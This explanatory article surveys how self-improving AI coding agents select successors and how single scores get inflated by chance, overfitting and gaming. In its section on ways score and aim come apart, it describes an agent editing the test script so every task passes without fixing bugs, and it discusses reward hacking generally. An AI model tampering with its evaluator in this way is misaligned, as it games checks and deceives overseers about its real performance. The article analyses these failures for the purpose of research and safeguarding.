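# How self-improving AI systems select their successors, and how single scores get gamed

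## Self-improvement loops and the scores that steer them

A self-improving AI system proposes changes to itself, tests each changed version on a set of tasks, and keeps the versions that score well. Most current examples are built around a large language model, and many are coding agents, in which the model reads, edits and runs software. Coding agents are the natural place to start, as Robeyns and colleagues observed in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), because an agent is itself software. It can use the same skills to repair its own code that it uses to repair other people's.

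### One round of a loop

Suppose a coding agent solves 50 out of 100 software tasks. Each task consists of a code repository with a known bug and some tests that pass once the bug is fixed. Logs of the failed runs show that the agent often never opens the file containing the bug, because its search tool matches only file names. A language model reads the logs and rewrites the tool so that it also searches file contents. The altered agent solves 52 of the same 100 tasks. Because it scored higher, it replaces the original, and the next round starts from it.

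The model that wrote the new tool is the proposer. The altered agent is a candidate until it is adopted or rejected, and the version the proposer modified is its parent. The tests and the script that counts the passes are the evaluator, and the 100 tasks are the evaluation set. An acceptance rule, which some papers call a gate, determines whether the candidate replaces the incumbent, the version currently in use. Here, the candidate replaces the incumbent if it scores higher. The parent is also the incumbent in this example, but many systems pick parents from an archive of earlier versions, including versions that were never the best.

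The search tool is part of the agent's harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code that surround the language model and turn its text into actions. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides a harness into four parts. The first selects which earlier messages and results the model sees again. The second controls the run by limiting the number of turns and breaking repetitive loops. The third is the action interface, which includes the search tool. It translates the model's output into shell commands and file edits and passes the results back. The fourth runs tests or other checks before the agent stops.

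Shah and Kathrotia describe the loop as a cycle of diagnosing failures, proposing an edit, validating the candidate, and deploying or archiving it. Diagnosis can be hard because a run can fail through a fault in the harness or a limit of the model. If the model's reasoning included the right fix but the edit tool rejected the patch, the harness is at fault. If every tool worked but every attempt still got the logic wrong, a new tool is unlikely to help.

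Real systems typically make changes as modest as a better search tool. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent from Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia, improved its own file viewer and added a step that validates patches, according to Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*.

### What the system may change

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at time t as a pair (θₜ, Σₜ), where θ is the language model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and Σ is the harness, which the survey calls the scaffold. Self-improvement is a lasting change to either one. A memory entry kept for later tasks counts, but notes that an agent makes during a single task and then discards do not.

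Changing a model's weights requires training. In the usual method, which *Evo²* (2026) outlines, the model generates solutions, task feedback identifies the useful ones, and the model trains on those. This is slow and expensive, and it affects everything the model does. Harness edits are quicker and easier to undo, since a bad tool can be removed by restoring a file. Research attention has accordingly shifted towards harnesses, a change that *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) dates to 2026. *Evo²* combines the two approaches by using the outcomes of harness edits to train the model that writes them.

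A system may also change its training recipe, and then it matters whether the acceptance rule accepts the recipe or only a model trained with it. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a proposer that lowers the learning rate (the size of each training step), trains a new copy of the model and sees higher accuracy. The system could keep that copy, or it could use the lower learning rate in all future training. The copy's good results support keeping it, but they are much weaker evidence for the recipe, since another training run with the same settings might turn out worse. Evidence about the recipe has to come from repeated runs.

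Many changes inside the harness add a reusable component, such as a tool, a skill (a stored routine for some job), a rule in the prompt or a memory entry. Some designs also let the system edit the process that improves it. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) lists five axes of self-modification: the rules by which the system learns, the range of functions it can represent, its internal structure, the computing substrate it runs on, and the mechanism that selects and approves edits. Shah and Kathrotia want to keep the evaluator out of the agent's reach by putting grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside its sandbox, the closed environment in which it works.

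### From proof to measurement

Accepting a change because it scored 52% against 50% is a compromise. The classic ideal, described in *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), is a machine that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility.

A Gödel machine starts with two programs running side by side. *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) interview with a researcher who was then trying to build such a machine, calls them Solver and Searcher. Solver works on the tasks, while Searcher looks for a rewrite of the machine's code and a proof that running it now yields higher utility than leaving the code as it is. The proof starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code (including Searcher), whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function, typically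 the expected sum of rewards over the rest of the machine's life. Once Searcher finds such a proof, the rewrite runs and may replace any part of the software, including Searcher.

A machine that leaves its code as it is keeps searching and might find a better rewrite later. The proof therefore has to show that switching now beats waiting, which is why Schmidhuber calls each accepted change globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the utility function. A test score doesn't guarantee this, because the better search tool may add two solved tasks now and still lead the search away from a larger gain.

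Schmidhuber concedes that the machine must pass over any improvement it cannot prove. Some improvements have no proof, because every consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Others have proofs too long to find in the time available. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) discusses a further difficulty, the Löbian obstacle, which arises when agents that rely on proof build successors. The agent has to prove that its successor reasons consistently, but a consistent theory rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so each successor may have to reason with a weaker theory than its maker. Steunebrink counted this obstacle among the possible hurdles for an implementation. He was also unsure how well theorem provers would handle code that contains the prover and is running while they reason about it.

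Schmidhuber's proofs can handle uncertainty, because his axioms can include probability theory and he defines utility as an expected value. Wu and colleagues see the difficulty in obtaining the model and the proof that a complex learning system would require. Proving that the search tool helps, for example, would require axioms about how a large language model reacts to a reworded tool description and about the bugs that users will bring, and nobody has such axioms. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Darwin Gödel Machine* with a tool for running tests. A version that suits one setup may confuse a coding agent in another, even though adding such a tool can seem an obvious improvement. They therefore drop the proof and try each new version of the agent on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks.

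Judging self-modifications by results is older than the Gödel machine. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and colleagues used a "success-story algorithm", which undid changes unless the learner had collected reward faster since making them. In the 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO had already rewritten its own problem-solving rules, though Ren and colleagues note that it relied on its user to judge the output and remove bad rules. Older systems searched through low-level code or raw weights, where almost every change is useless, while a language model can read a log and write a plausible repair. Because plausible repairs are now easy to produce, the results depend heavily on the test used to choose among them.

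### True performance and measured score

The test sees only a sample. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, set this out in a notation that is easy to use. Let Q be the distribution of tasks that the system should be good at. Let W be one random draw from Q, including any randomness in the run itself, and let s(A, W) be the score, between 0 and 1, that system A gets on it. The true performance of A is its expected score:

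V(A) = E[s(A, W)]

The evaluator has only n sampled tasks, W₁ to Wₙ, and reports their average:

V̂(A) = [s(A, W₁) + … + s(A, Wₙ)] / n

When each task is scored pass or fail, V(A) is the probability that A solves a randomly drawn task, and V̂(A) is the share of test tasks it solved. The 50% and 52% in the example are both values of V̂, since the loop never measures V directly.

A candidate B improves on an incumbent A if V(B) − V(A) is greater than zero. Adopting B when the difference is zero or negative is a false acceptance. Useless changes count as false acceptances because they alter what later proposals build on and the system has spent effort on them. Wu and colleagues report useless and harmful changes separately.

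How well V̂ estimates V depends on where the tasks came from and when the system was built. If the tasks are independent draws from Q, and the designers fixed the system before anyone drew them, then V̂ is right on average and its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many tasks halve the error. A benchmark of Python bugs fails the first condition for an agent that people will use on every programming language. A self-improvement loop also makes the second condition hard to meet, because it creates new systems after the tasks are chosen, often with access to the results on those tasks.

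The acceptance rule may also rank candidates by something other than V̂. Wang and colleagues distinguish true and measured performance from a third quantity, the utility by which the agent selects its own changes. Robeyns and colleagues' agent, for instance, considers cost and speed as well as benchmark results when it edits itself. A cheaper agent can be a sensible choice without being more capable. A scalar score (a single number used to rank candidates) does not show which of its ingredients improved.

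### Three ways in which score and aim come apart

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In a self-improvement loop, the score is a target by design. Gaming is any rise in the score without a matching rise in what it should measure, whether or not it was intended. The more common term is reward hacking, which *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) defines in much the same way. This broad definition covers both scores raised by chance and scores raised by tampering with the test, and the remedy for one does little against the other.

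Chance can raise an agent's score even when the tasks and the evaluator have no flaws. Suppose the new search tool makes no difference, and the agent's true performance is 50% with or without it. On 100 fresh tasks, the altered agent will still solve 52 or more about 38% of the time, which is how often a fair coin lands heads at least 52 times in 100 tosses. A rule that accepts any change scoring 52 or more would therefore adopt a useless tool in more than a third of such trials. On another set of tasks, the altered agent would be no more likely to do well than the original.

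A candidate can also fit the particular tasks in the test. Say that five of the 100 tasks come from one repository, which keeps its settings in an oddly named folder. The proposer finds this in the logs and adds a rule to the prompt to look in that folder first. The agent now correctly solves two more tasks. It will solve them again if the test is repeated, so a rerun on the same tasks will not expose the problem. The rule is useless on other repositories, or wastes a little time. Sun and colleagues attribute this kind of false acceptance to reusing the evaluation set, whereas lucky candidates would appear even if every round had new tasks.

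Exploiting the evaluator is a different problem, because the score on each task is wrong. Suppose the evaluator counts a task as solved whenever the test script finishes without an error, and the agent has permission to edit that script. A candidate that makes the script exit at once will pass every task without fixing any bugs. This is a shortcut, a way to raise the score that does not depend on the ability the test should measure. Neither new tasks nor a larger n helps, because the trick works every time. When s is faulty, the expected score is wrong too, so V can serve as true performance only if s is the score a sound evaluator would give. Finding the fault takes a different evaluator, or a person who opens the repository and sees that the bug is still there.

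## How parents and candidates are chosen

A self-improvement loop has to select which stored version to modify next and which version to adopt. The simplest loops use one rule for both, so the highest scorer is deployed and becomes the next parent. Systems with an archive can separate the two decisions. They may keep modifying a mediocre version because it could lead to better ones, and still deploy a different version when the search ends.

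Choosing a poor parent wastes a round of search, whereas adopting a poor candidate leaves people using a worse system. It therefore makes sense to take risks when choosing parents and to demand solid evidence before adopting anything.

### Greedy replacement and best-of-K

The loop followed a greedy rule when it replaced the coding agent that solved 50 tasks with one that solved 52. If the new agent had scored no higher, the loop would have deleted it and tried again from the old one.

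The greedy rule compares only two totals, so it ignores which tasks each version solved. It also discards every rejected candidate, so it can miss an improvement that takes two steps. Suppose a new format for the agent's notes makes it solve two fewer tasks at first, but would later support a planner that lets it solve ten more. A greedy loop rejects the format and never tries the planner with it.

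Best-of-K tests K candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. If four edits of the same parent score 48, 51, 53 and 50, the loop keeps the third. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) uses this method as a baseline, with 96 candidates per run. A language model wrote edits to a simple coding agent or its first-generation children, and the researchers kept the edit that did best on 16 programming problems. On separate problems, the selected agents beat the original by an average of 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points, depending on the model and the benchmark. That is a small gain for 96 attempts, though 16 problems are a weak basis for ranking so many candidates.

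### Combining score, cost and time

The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) is greedy with a memory. It stores every version with its results, and the best version so far writes the next edit, using itself as the base. Robeyns and colleagues define "best" by a utility that mixes the benchmark score (from 0 to 1) with the cost and running time per problem:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost / $10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time / 300 s))

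If the agent runs out of time on a problem, U is halved. With these weights, saving one dollar or 30 seconds per problem raises U as much as five percentage points of score. An agent that fails every problem instantly and for free gets U = 0.5, the same as an agent that solves every problem just inside the time limit at $10 each.

SICA's score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in Python projects, rose from 17% to 53% in a run of 15 rounds that cost about $7,000. The score was 47% at round 9, fell to 27% at round 13 and reached 53% at round 14. A bad round did little lasting damage because the next edit started from the best version rather than the latest. Robeyns and colleagues attribute much of the early gain to faster and cheaper file editing, which helps under a five-minute limit. They also found that the first ideas strongly influenced later ones, so a run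 that began with a poor idea tended to produce variations on it.

The published pseudocode picks the best agent to write each edit but returns the last agent, which may not be the best. In this run, the last agent solved 51% of the SWE-bench tasks, slightly fewer than the one before it, but cost $1.70 per problem instead of $2.20.

### Sampling parents from an archive

The Darwin Gödel Machine discards far less. A candidate enters its archive if it compiles and can still edit a codebase, even if it scores below its parent. The system then draws parents at random, with odds that favour agents with high scores and few children. For agent i, with score αᵢ between 0 and 1 and nᵢ working children, Zhang, Hu and colleagues compute:

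sᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (αᵢ − 0.5)))

hᵢ = 1 / (1 + nᵢ)

wᵢ = sᵢ × hᵢ

pᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N)

The first line is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that equals 0.5 at a score of 50% and falls steeply at lower scores. The second is a bonus that shrinks with each working child. Their product is the agent's weight, and dividing it by the total weight of all N eligible agents gives the agent's probability of selection. Agents with a perfect score are not eligible, since their benchmark score cannot improve.

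With three agents and invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Agent | Score | Working children | s | h | w | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 1 | 0.047 | 17% |
| B | 40% | 1 | 0.269 | 0.5 | 0.134 | 48% |
| C | 50% | 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 35% |

A greedy rule would choose C every time. Here B is the most likely parent because C has already had four working children. Even A is chosen about one time in six. If none of them had children, C would be chosen 61% of the time and A 6%.

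The formula doesn't account for how many tests a score is based on or which tasks the agent solved. It also counts children regardless of quality, so C's four children lower its chances equally whether they were excellent or useless.

Testing every agent on a full benchmark would cost too much, so the Darwin Gödel Machine evaluates in stages. On SWE-bench, each new agent first gets 10 tasks that check whether it can edit code at all. If it passes, it gets 50 more. Agents that solve over 40% of those 60 tasks and rank among the top two in the archive go on to 200. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, an agent must solve more than 40% of the first 10 tasks to move on to the larger test. Ten tasks give only a rough measure of ability, and an agent that solves half of such tasks on average would miss the cutoff about 38% of the time.

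### What the Darwin Gödel Machine achieved

After 80 rounds, the best agent scored 50% on SWE-bench, up from 20% for the first agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gain was larger on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, from 14% to 38%. The first agent scored about the same on both sets, so the 50 tasks were not noticeably easier for it. The later gap suggests that part of the gain was specific to the tasks used for selection.

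Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed or changed. The Polyglot figures here are for the smaller task set:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy: always modifies the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No self-modification of the editor: the first agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

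The version without an archive did worst, but it is a weak test of what an archive adds because each working candidate replaces its parent even when it scores much lower. The greedy version is a fairer comparison. It achieved about two thirds of the full system's SWE-bench gain, leaving roughly 10 points attributable to the wider choice of parents. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead over the greedy version is probably real if greedy runs vary as little.

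Cost complicates the comparison too. The full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and $22,000, while the versions without an archive or without self-modification cost about $10,000 each. Some of the difference may come from agents that spent more on each task.

The family tree of the best SWE-bench agent gives more direct evidence for keeping weak versions. Two of its ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored below their parents. A strictly greedy loop would have deleted both, so the final agent would never have been produced.

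Zhang, Hu and colleagues then tested whether the improvements depended on the conditions of the search. On SWE-bench, they replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model used in the search, with two others. The evolved agent beat the first agent by 33% to 23% with o3-mini, and by 59.5% to 19% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of the gains also transferred between benchmarks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, against 14.2% for the first agent, and the one evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, against 20%. A version evolved only on Python tasks did about as well in other languages as a version evolved on all of them.

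Transfer was much weaker for the agent evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini. With the two Claude models, it scored only slightly higher than the first agent (33.3% against 32%, and 36.8% against 35.6%), a lead of about three tasks out of 225 each time. Zhang, Hu and colleagues read this as further evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but such small leads fit better with the explanation that the changes mainly compensated for weaknesses of o3-mini.

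### Program databases and evaluation cascades

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms, applies similar ideas to programs that solve a given problem, such as finding a mathematical construction. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it keeps a population of programs, a language model rewrites some of the better ones, and an evaluator runs and scores each new program. AlphaEvolve need not rewrite itself, but self-improving agents must also choose what to keep.

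*ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that AlphaEvolve's paper describes its database only briefly, as a combination of a feature grid (the MAP-Elites method) and separate populations called islands. In OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart, a new program joins its parent's island. The database assigns it to a grid cell based on features such as its complexity and how much it differs from other programs. The program takes the cell if the cell is empty or if the program scores higher than the current occupant.

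If the best short program scores 60 and a new long one scores 80, the short program survives because the two are in different cells. A second short program that scores 59 is discarded if it falls in the same cell as the first, even if it uses a different method that the features do not capture. The designers' choice of features therefore determines which kinds of variety survive.

AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve both divide their programs into islands, which evolve separately and occasionally pass their best programs to other islands. According to *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), they do this to guard against premature convergence, in which the whole population becomes variants of one early success. DeepEvolve, a related system described in *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), keeps up to 25 programs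 on five islands by default. It takes the best program on the current island as the parent with probability 0.7 and explores otherwise.

A stored program can also be useful without becoming a parent. OpenEvolve adds a few "inspiration" programs to the language model's prompt. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) points out that this changes what the model can borrow from but not the rule for selecting parents. A greedy loop that deletes losing programs can't reuse them in this way.

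*GAE* (2026) describes OpenEvolve's cascade, a series of validation stages for scoring programs. Quick checks come first, and programs that fail them never reach the slower ones. This saves computing time, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's staged tests do. The drawback in both systems is that the first stage is itself an acceptance rule, so a good program that fails a crude check is rejected without further testing.

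### Rating an agent by its descendants

SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine both rely on the assumption that high-scoring agents are also good at producing better agents. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and found only a weak relationship between an agent's score and this ability. Their system rates each agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants.

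The quantity they would like to know is clade metaproductivity, or CMP. If the search continues from now until the budget runs out, then

CMP(a) = E[U(the agent finally chosen from the clade of a)]

where U is performance on the benchmark tasks. An agent that solves little itself can have a high CMP if its line of descent will eventually contain a very good one. A 2018 paper, *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, had a similar idea and scored each program by the expected number of steps from it to the best program.

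Wang, Piękos and colleagues prove that access to the true CMP would be enough to reproduce the decisions of a Gödel machine in a simplified setting. Only the final agent's performance counts in this setting, tests are repeatable, searching for proofs is free, and every self-modification costs one unit of the budget. In practice nobody knows the true CMP, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it from the results so far:

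estimated CMP(a) = tests passed by the whole clade / tests taken by the whole clade

Suppose agent P passed 4 of its own 10 tests, and its three children passed 20 of 30 between them. Agent Q passed 6 of 10, and its three children passed 12 of 30. Pooling each agent's tests with its children's gives clade estimates of 24/40 = 60% for P and 18/40 = 45% for Q. The Darwin Gödel Machine would give Q almost three times P's weight, because Q has the higher score of its own and both agents have the same number of children. The Huxley-Gödel Machine favours P because it uses the clade estimates.

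The system chooses a parent by Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing among options with uncertain success rates. For each agent, it draws a random success rate from the range that the results make plausible, and the agent with the highest draw becomes the parent. Simply picking the highest estimate could overlook an agent that has few results but is better than it looks. With Thompson sampling, such an agent has a wide range, so its draw is sometimes high, while the draw for an agent whose clade has failed many tests almost never is.

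The plausible range is a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion:

Beta(τ × (1 + passes), τ × (1 + failures))

With τ = 1, the system samples a value for P from Beta(25, 17) and one for Q from Beta(19, 23), and P's value is higher about nine times in ten. The system raises τ as the budget runs down, which narrows the distributions and makes Q less likely to get the higher value near the end.

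SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine run a batch of tests on each new agent immediately. The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead decides at every step whether to create an agent or test an existing one on a single extra task. It again uses Thompson sampling to choose which agent to test, but this time based on each agent's own results, so an agent that fails its first few tasks soon stops receiving more.

The final agent is the one whose own success rate, estimated at a cautious, low percentile, is highest, regardless of how its descendants perform. Suppose one agent passed 9 of 10 tests and another passed 80 of 100. At the 5th percentile, their estimated success rates are about 64% and 73%, so the second agent is chosen despite its lower average. An agent can therefore become a parent after a lucky streak on a few tasks without being chosen as the final agent that people use.

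Across SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, the scores that guide SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine had correlations of 0.27 to 0.44 with an agent's long-term success in producing good descendants, so they accounted for at most about a fifth of the variation. The clade estimate had higher correlations, 0.63 and 0.78. Part of this advantage may come from the clade estimate using more test results than a single agent's score, since noise in that score weakens its correlation with any other measure.

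The effect on the final agents was smaller. The Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 34 of 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks (56.7%), while the two earlier methods solved 30 (50%) and 32 (53.3%). SICA, one of the earlier methods, had stopped with repeated errors after using 45% of its budget. The difference in computing time was more striking, with the Huxley-Gödel Machine using 2.38 times fewer processor hours.

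Another alternative to raw scores is to compare agents directly. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) uses a judge to pick the better of two agents, then fits a Bradley-Terry model to many such results. The model ranks agents from their wins and losses, much as chess ratings rank players, and the ranking guides the choice of parent. The judge doesn't have to give an absolute score, but the judge's biases still affect the ranking.

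### When the improver can change too

The link between an agent's skill at tasks and its ability to improve itself is especially doubtful outside programming. An agent that gets better at reviewing research papers does not necessarily get better at editing its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) divides each agent into a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which writes changes to the agent's code. Both are part of one editable program, so the meta agent can also rewrite itself.

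The archive works as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, but the parent-selection rule differs slightly. In the main experiments, the agents cannot change this rule or the evaluation. According to the restatement in *Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026), the midpoint of the sigmoid is the average of the three best scores in the archive instead of a fixed 50%, and an agent with n children has its weight multiplied by exp(−(n/8)³). This penalty is mild for the first few children and becomes severe after about eight. For agents A, B and C in the earlier example, the chances of being chosen become 11%, 40% and 49%, so the best agent is now the most likely parent.

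The moving midpoint matters more as agents improve. Under the fixed midpoint, scores of 80% and 90% give sigmoid values of 0.95 and 0.98, so the rule barely distinguishes them. A midpoint that rises with the best scores keeps their values further apart.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested the system on predicting whether a conference accepted a paper and on designing reward functions, the formulas used to train a simulated robot. On separate test tasks, the median score rose from 0 to 0.71 on paper review and from 0.06 to 0.37 on robotics. The zero is misleading because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format. A Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand to these tasks reached 0.59 and 0.35, and the differences between the two systems were not statistically significant.

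A more revealing experiment measured the meta agent separately from the task agent. The researchers gave a fixed meta agent 50 attempts to improve a task agent for grading mathematics solutions, and recorded the best resulting agent's gain on test tasks. The original meta agent achieved a median gain of 0. Meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics achieved 0.62, starting from the same simple task agent. When the researchers transferred only the evolved task agents and kept the original meta agent, the gain was 0.10. The larger gain therefore came mostly from the evolved meta agents' ability to improve agents in a new field, rather than from skill at the old tasks. The evolved meta agents had added records of past performance and notes on which changes had worked.

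Starting with the evolved programs seems to help mostly early on. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 rounds, runs that began with those programs reached 0.64 on mathematics grading and runs that began from scratch reached 0.61, and the difference was again not significant.

### Predicting an edit's effect

All these rules rely on testing candidates, which is expensive. Zhang, Hu and colleagues estimated that testing a single agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs $350. Darzi and colleagues point out that the Huxley-Gödel Machine's sampling rule also gives every untested agent with no descendants the same distribution, whatever its edit contains. Several groups have therefore tried to predict an edit's effect from the code.

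Xie and colleagues add a forecaster to HyperAgents. This program calls a language model, reads a proposed edit and the history of earlier ones, and predicts how the new agent will do on each task. If the predicted total falls below the parent's actual score, the meta agent sees the forecast and gets one chance to revise the edit. The loop then tests the candidate regardless of what the forecaster now predicts, so a wrong forecast can lead to a worse revision but cannot exclude a candidate.

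The best score so far on Polyglot, averaged over 40 rounds, had a median across five runs of 0.306 with the forecaster and 0.210 without it. The forecaster makes its own language-model calls, and its lead shrank from 46% to about 11% when both methods had the same token budget. On 166 tasks not used in the search, agents selected with the forecaster gained 13.3 points over the first agent, compared with 5.4 points for ordinary HyperAgents. Asking the meta agent to reconsider each edit without a forecast helped less than showing it a forecast.

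The system also rewrites the forecaster, using a stricter acceptance rule than any it applies to agents. Every five rounds the meta agent proposes a new forecaster, which replaces the current one only if it predicts the results of the next five edits more accurately. Those results did not exist when the meta agent wrote the new forecaster, so it cannot have been fitted to them. In 28 such comparisons on Polyglot, the new version had the lower error on individual tasks 19 times.

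Darzi and colleagues use predicted scores to choose which edits to test. Each round, their method proposes eight edits and tests only the one ranked highest by a linear formula, which uses the parent's success rate and eight numbers that summarise the text of the edit. The rankings were only loosely related to the measured results, with rank correlations between 0.18 and 0.34. Even so, after the same number of test runs, the agents it found were on average at least as good as those found with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's parent-selection rule. The largest lead was 2.7 points, on Polyglot with GPT-4o. On HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems, the GPT-4o lead was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 4.7, which includes zero.

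Training the formula on the 96 initial edits used most of the budget, leaving 24 candidates for the search itself, compared with 144 or 176 for the other method. Such a filter's mistakes also stay hidden, because a good edit that it ranks second is never tested, so no result can correct the filter.

Forecasts of which edits will work have the same weaknesses as the scores they learn from. *Rehearse* (2026) built a benchmark of 296 pairs of edits to test whether a model can tell which edit in each pair worked. The benchmark counts an edit as working if it raised the task metric above the accepted baseline. A perfect forecaster would therefore predict that rise even if it came from luck or a flaw in the metric.

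### What an archive protects against

An archive protects a search against getting stuck by keeping versions that currently look like failures and letting the loop return to an earlier point when a line of development stops improving. The two dips in performance in the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent show how this can help.

The archive does not protect against a bad score, because the score determines how the system uses the archive. Suppose a fourth agent, D, joins A, B and C in the table above, and a fault in the evaluator gives it a score of 90%. Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula, D becomes the parent in about 78% of draws. Its share falls as it has children, but children that exploit the same fault also enter the archive with high scores. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine, those children's false passes would also raise the rating of every ancestor. In OpenEvolve, D would keep its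 cell over any program with a lower but valid score, and migration could copy D to other islands.

Information can also leak into the edits. When the Darwin Gödel Machine looks for its next improvement on SWE-bench, the model that diagnoses a failed task receives that task's private tests. The model is instructed to propose improvements that would help on any repository, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues found no hard-coded answers when they inspected the logs and modifications. The safeguards in this case were the instruction and the inspection, and the archive only preserved a record to inspect.

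That record does make recovery easier. Once someone discovers a fault, they can trace which agents descend from the first one to exploit it, then resume from an earlier version. But they need evidence other than the score to discover the fault. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues therefore kept their test tasks away from the agents, though they acknowledge that this does not stop agents from gaming the tasks used during the search.

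## How chance and repeated testing produce false improvements

An agent's score on randomly drawn tasks is right on average. But when a self-improvement loop picks a candidate for its high score, that score is too high on average, because lucky candidates are more likely to be picked. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

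Sun and colleagues trace false acceptances to three sources: choosing among several candidates in a round, testing again in every round, and writing candidates based on earlier results on the same tasks.

### Choosing the best of several candidates

Suppose a coding agent would solve half of all the tasks it might meet, and the evaluation set contains 40 of them. The standard error of its score, which is the typical distance between the score and true performance, is

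σ = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) ≈ 0.079

or 7.9 percentage points. A proposer now writes eight candidates that are exactly as good as the original, and the loop scores each one independently. On average, the highest of eight such scores lies about 1.42 standard errors above the true value. The winner therefore appears to solve about 61% of tasks. Its true performance is still 50%, and the 11-point gain will probably vanish on the next 40 tasks.

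The overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates, K. For independent and roughly normal errors it is at most σ√(2 ln K), and the formula becomes more accurate as K increases. With 40 tasks, the figures are:

| Candidates (K) | Expected overstatement | σ√(2 ln K) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 points | 9.3 points |
| 8 | 11.3 points | 16.1 points |
| 50 | 17.8 points | 22.1 points |
| 1,000 | 25.6 points | 29.4 points |

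Chance inflates the winning score much more when the evaluation set is small. Darzi and colleagues' best-of-K baseline chose among 96 candidates using 16 problems. If every candidate had a true success rate of 50% and the results were independent, the winner's score would be about 30 percentage points too high.

In most loops the scores are not independent, because all candidates face the same tasks and candidates edited from the same parent perform similarly on most of them. An unusually easy set of tasks therefore raises every score without favoring any candidate. If the eight candidates had identical results on 30 of the 40 tasks and differed by chance on the other ten, the winner's score would be about 5.5 points too high relative to the rest.

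When candidates really differ, the one with the highest score is often still the best choice, but its true lead is likely to be smaller than its measured lead.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated this effect with 500 test items and candidates of identical quality. The best score overstated true performance by 1.5 points with three candidates and by 4.0 points with 50. The formula gives about 6 points for 50 candidates, so it is a cautious upper estimate here. Ranking systems by their best candidate's score can also favor the one that tested more candidates. When two equally good systems were compared this way with three candidates each, the first won 48% of the comparisons. It won 94% when it had 50 candidates and the second still had three.

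Ordinary error bars don't correct this problem. In a related simulation, the usual 95% interval around the winner's score contained the true value in 96% of trials with one candidate, but in only 49% of trials with 50 candidates. The intervals were wide enough, but they were centred on scores that were too high.

### Testing again in every round

A loop that proposes one candidate per round avoids this choice but still runs many tests. Suppose its acceptance rule has a 5% chance of accepting a useless change. If the proposer makes 20 useless changes and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance is

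1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

After 100 useless changes it exceeds 99%, and the expected number of false acceptances is five.

The greedy rule does not limit its error rate to 5%. The rate depends on whether the loop scores the incumbent again in each round. Suppose that every candidate has the same 50% chance of solving a task as the incumbent, and that the loop draws 40 new tasks per round. If the loop scores both systems, they tie in about 9% of rounds, and the candidate wins half of the rest. The loop therefore accepts about 46 useless changes in 100 rounds.

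Now suppose the loop scores only the candidate and compares the result with the score that originally won the incumbent its place. The candidate has to beat every earlier score. Ignoring ties, candidate number t does so with probability 1/(t + 1), because any of the t + 1 scores so far is equally likely to be the highest. Over 100 rounds, the expected number of acceptances is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101 ≈ 4.2

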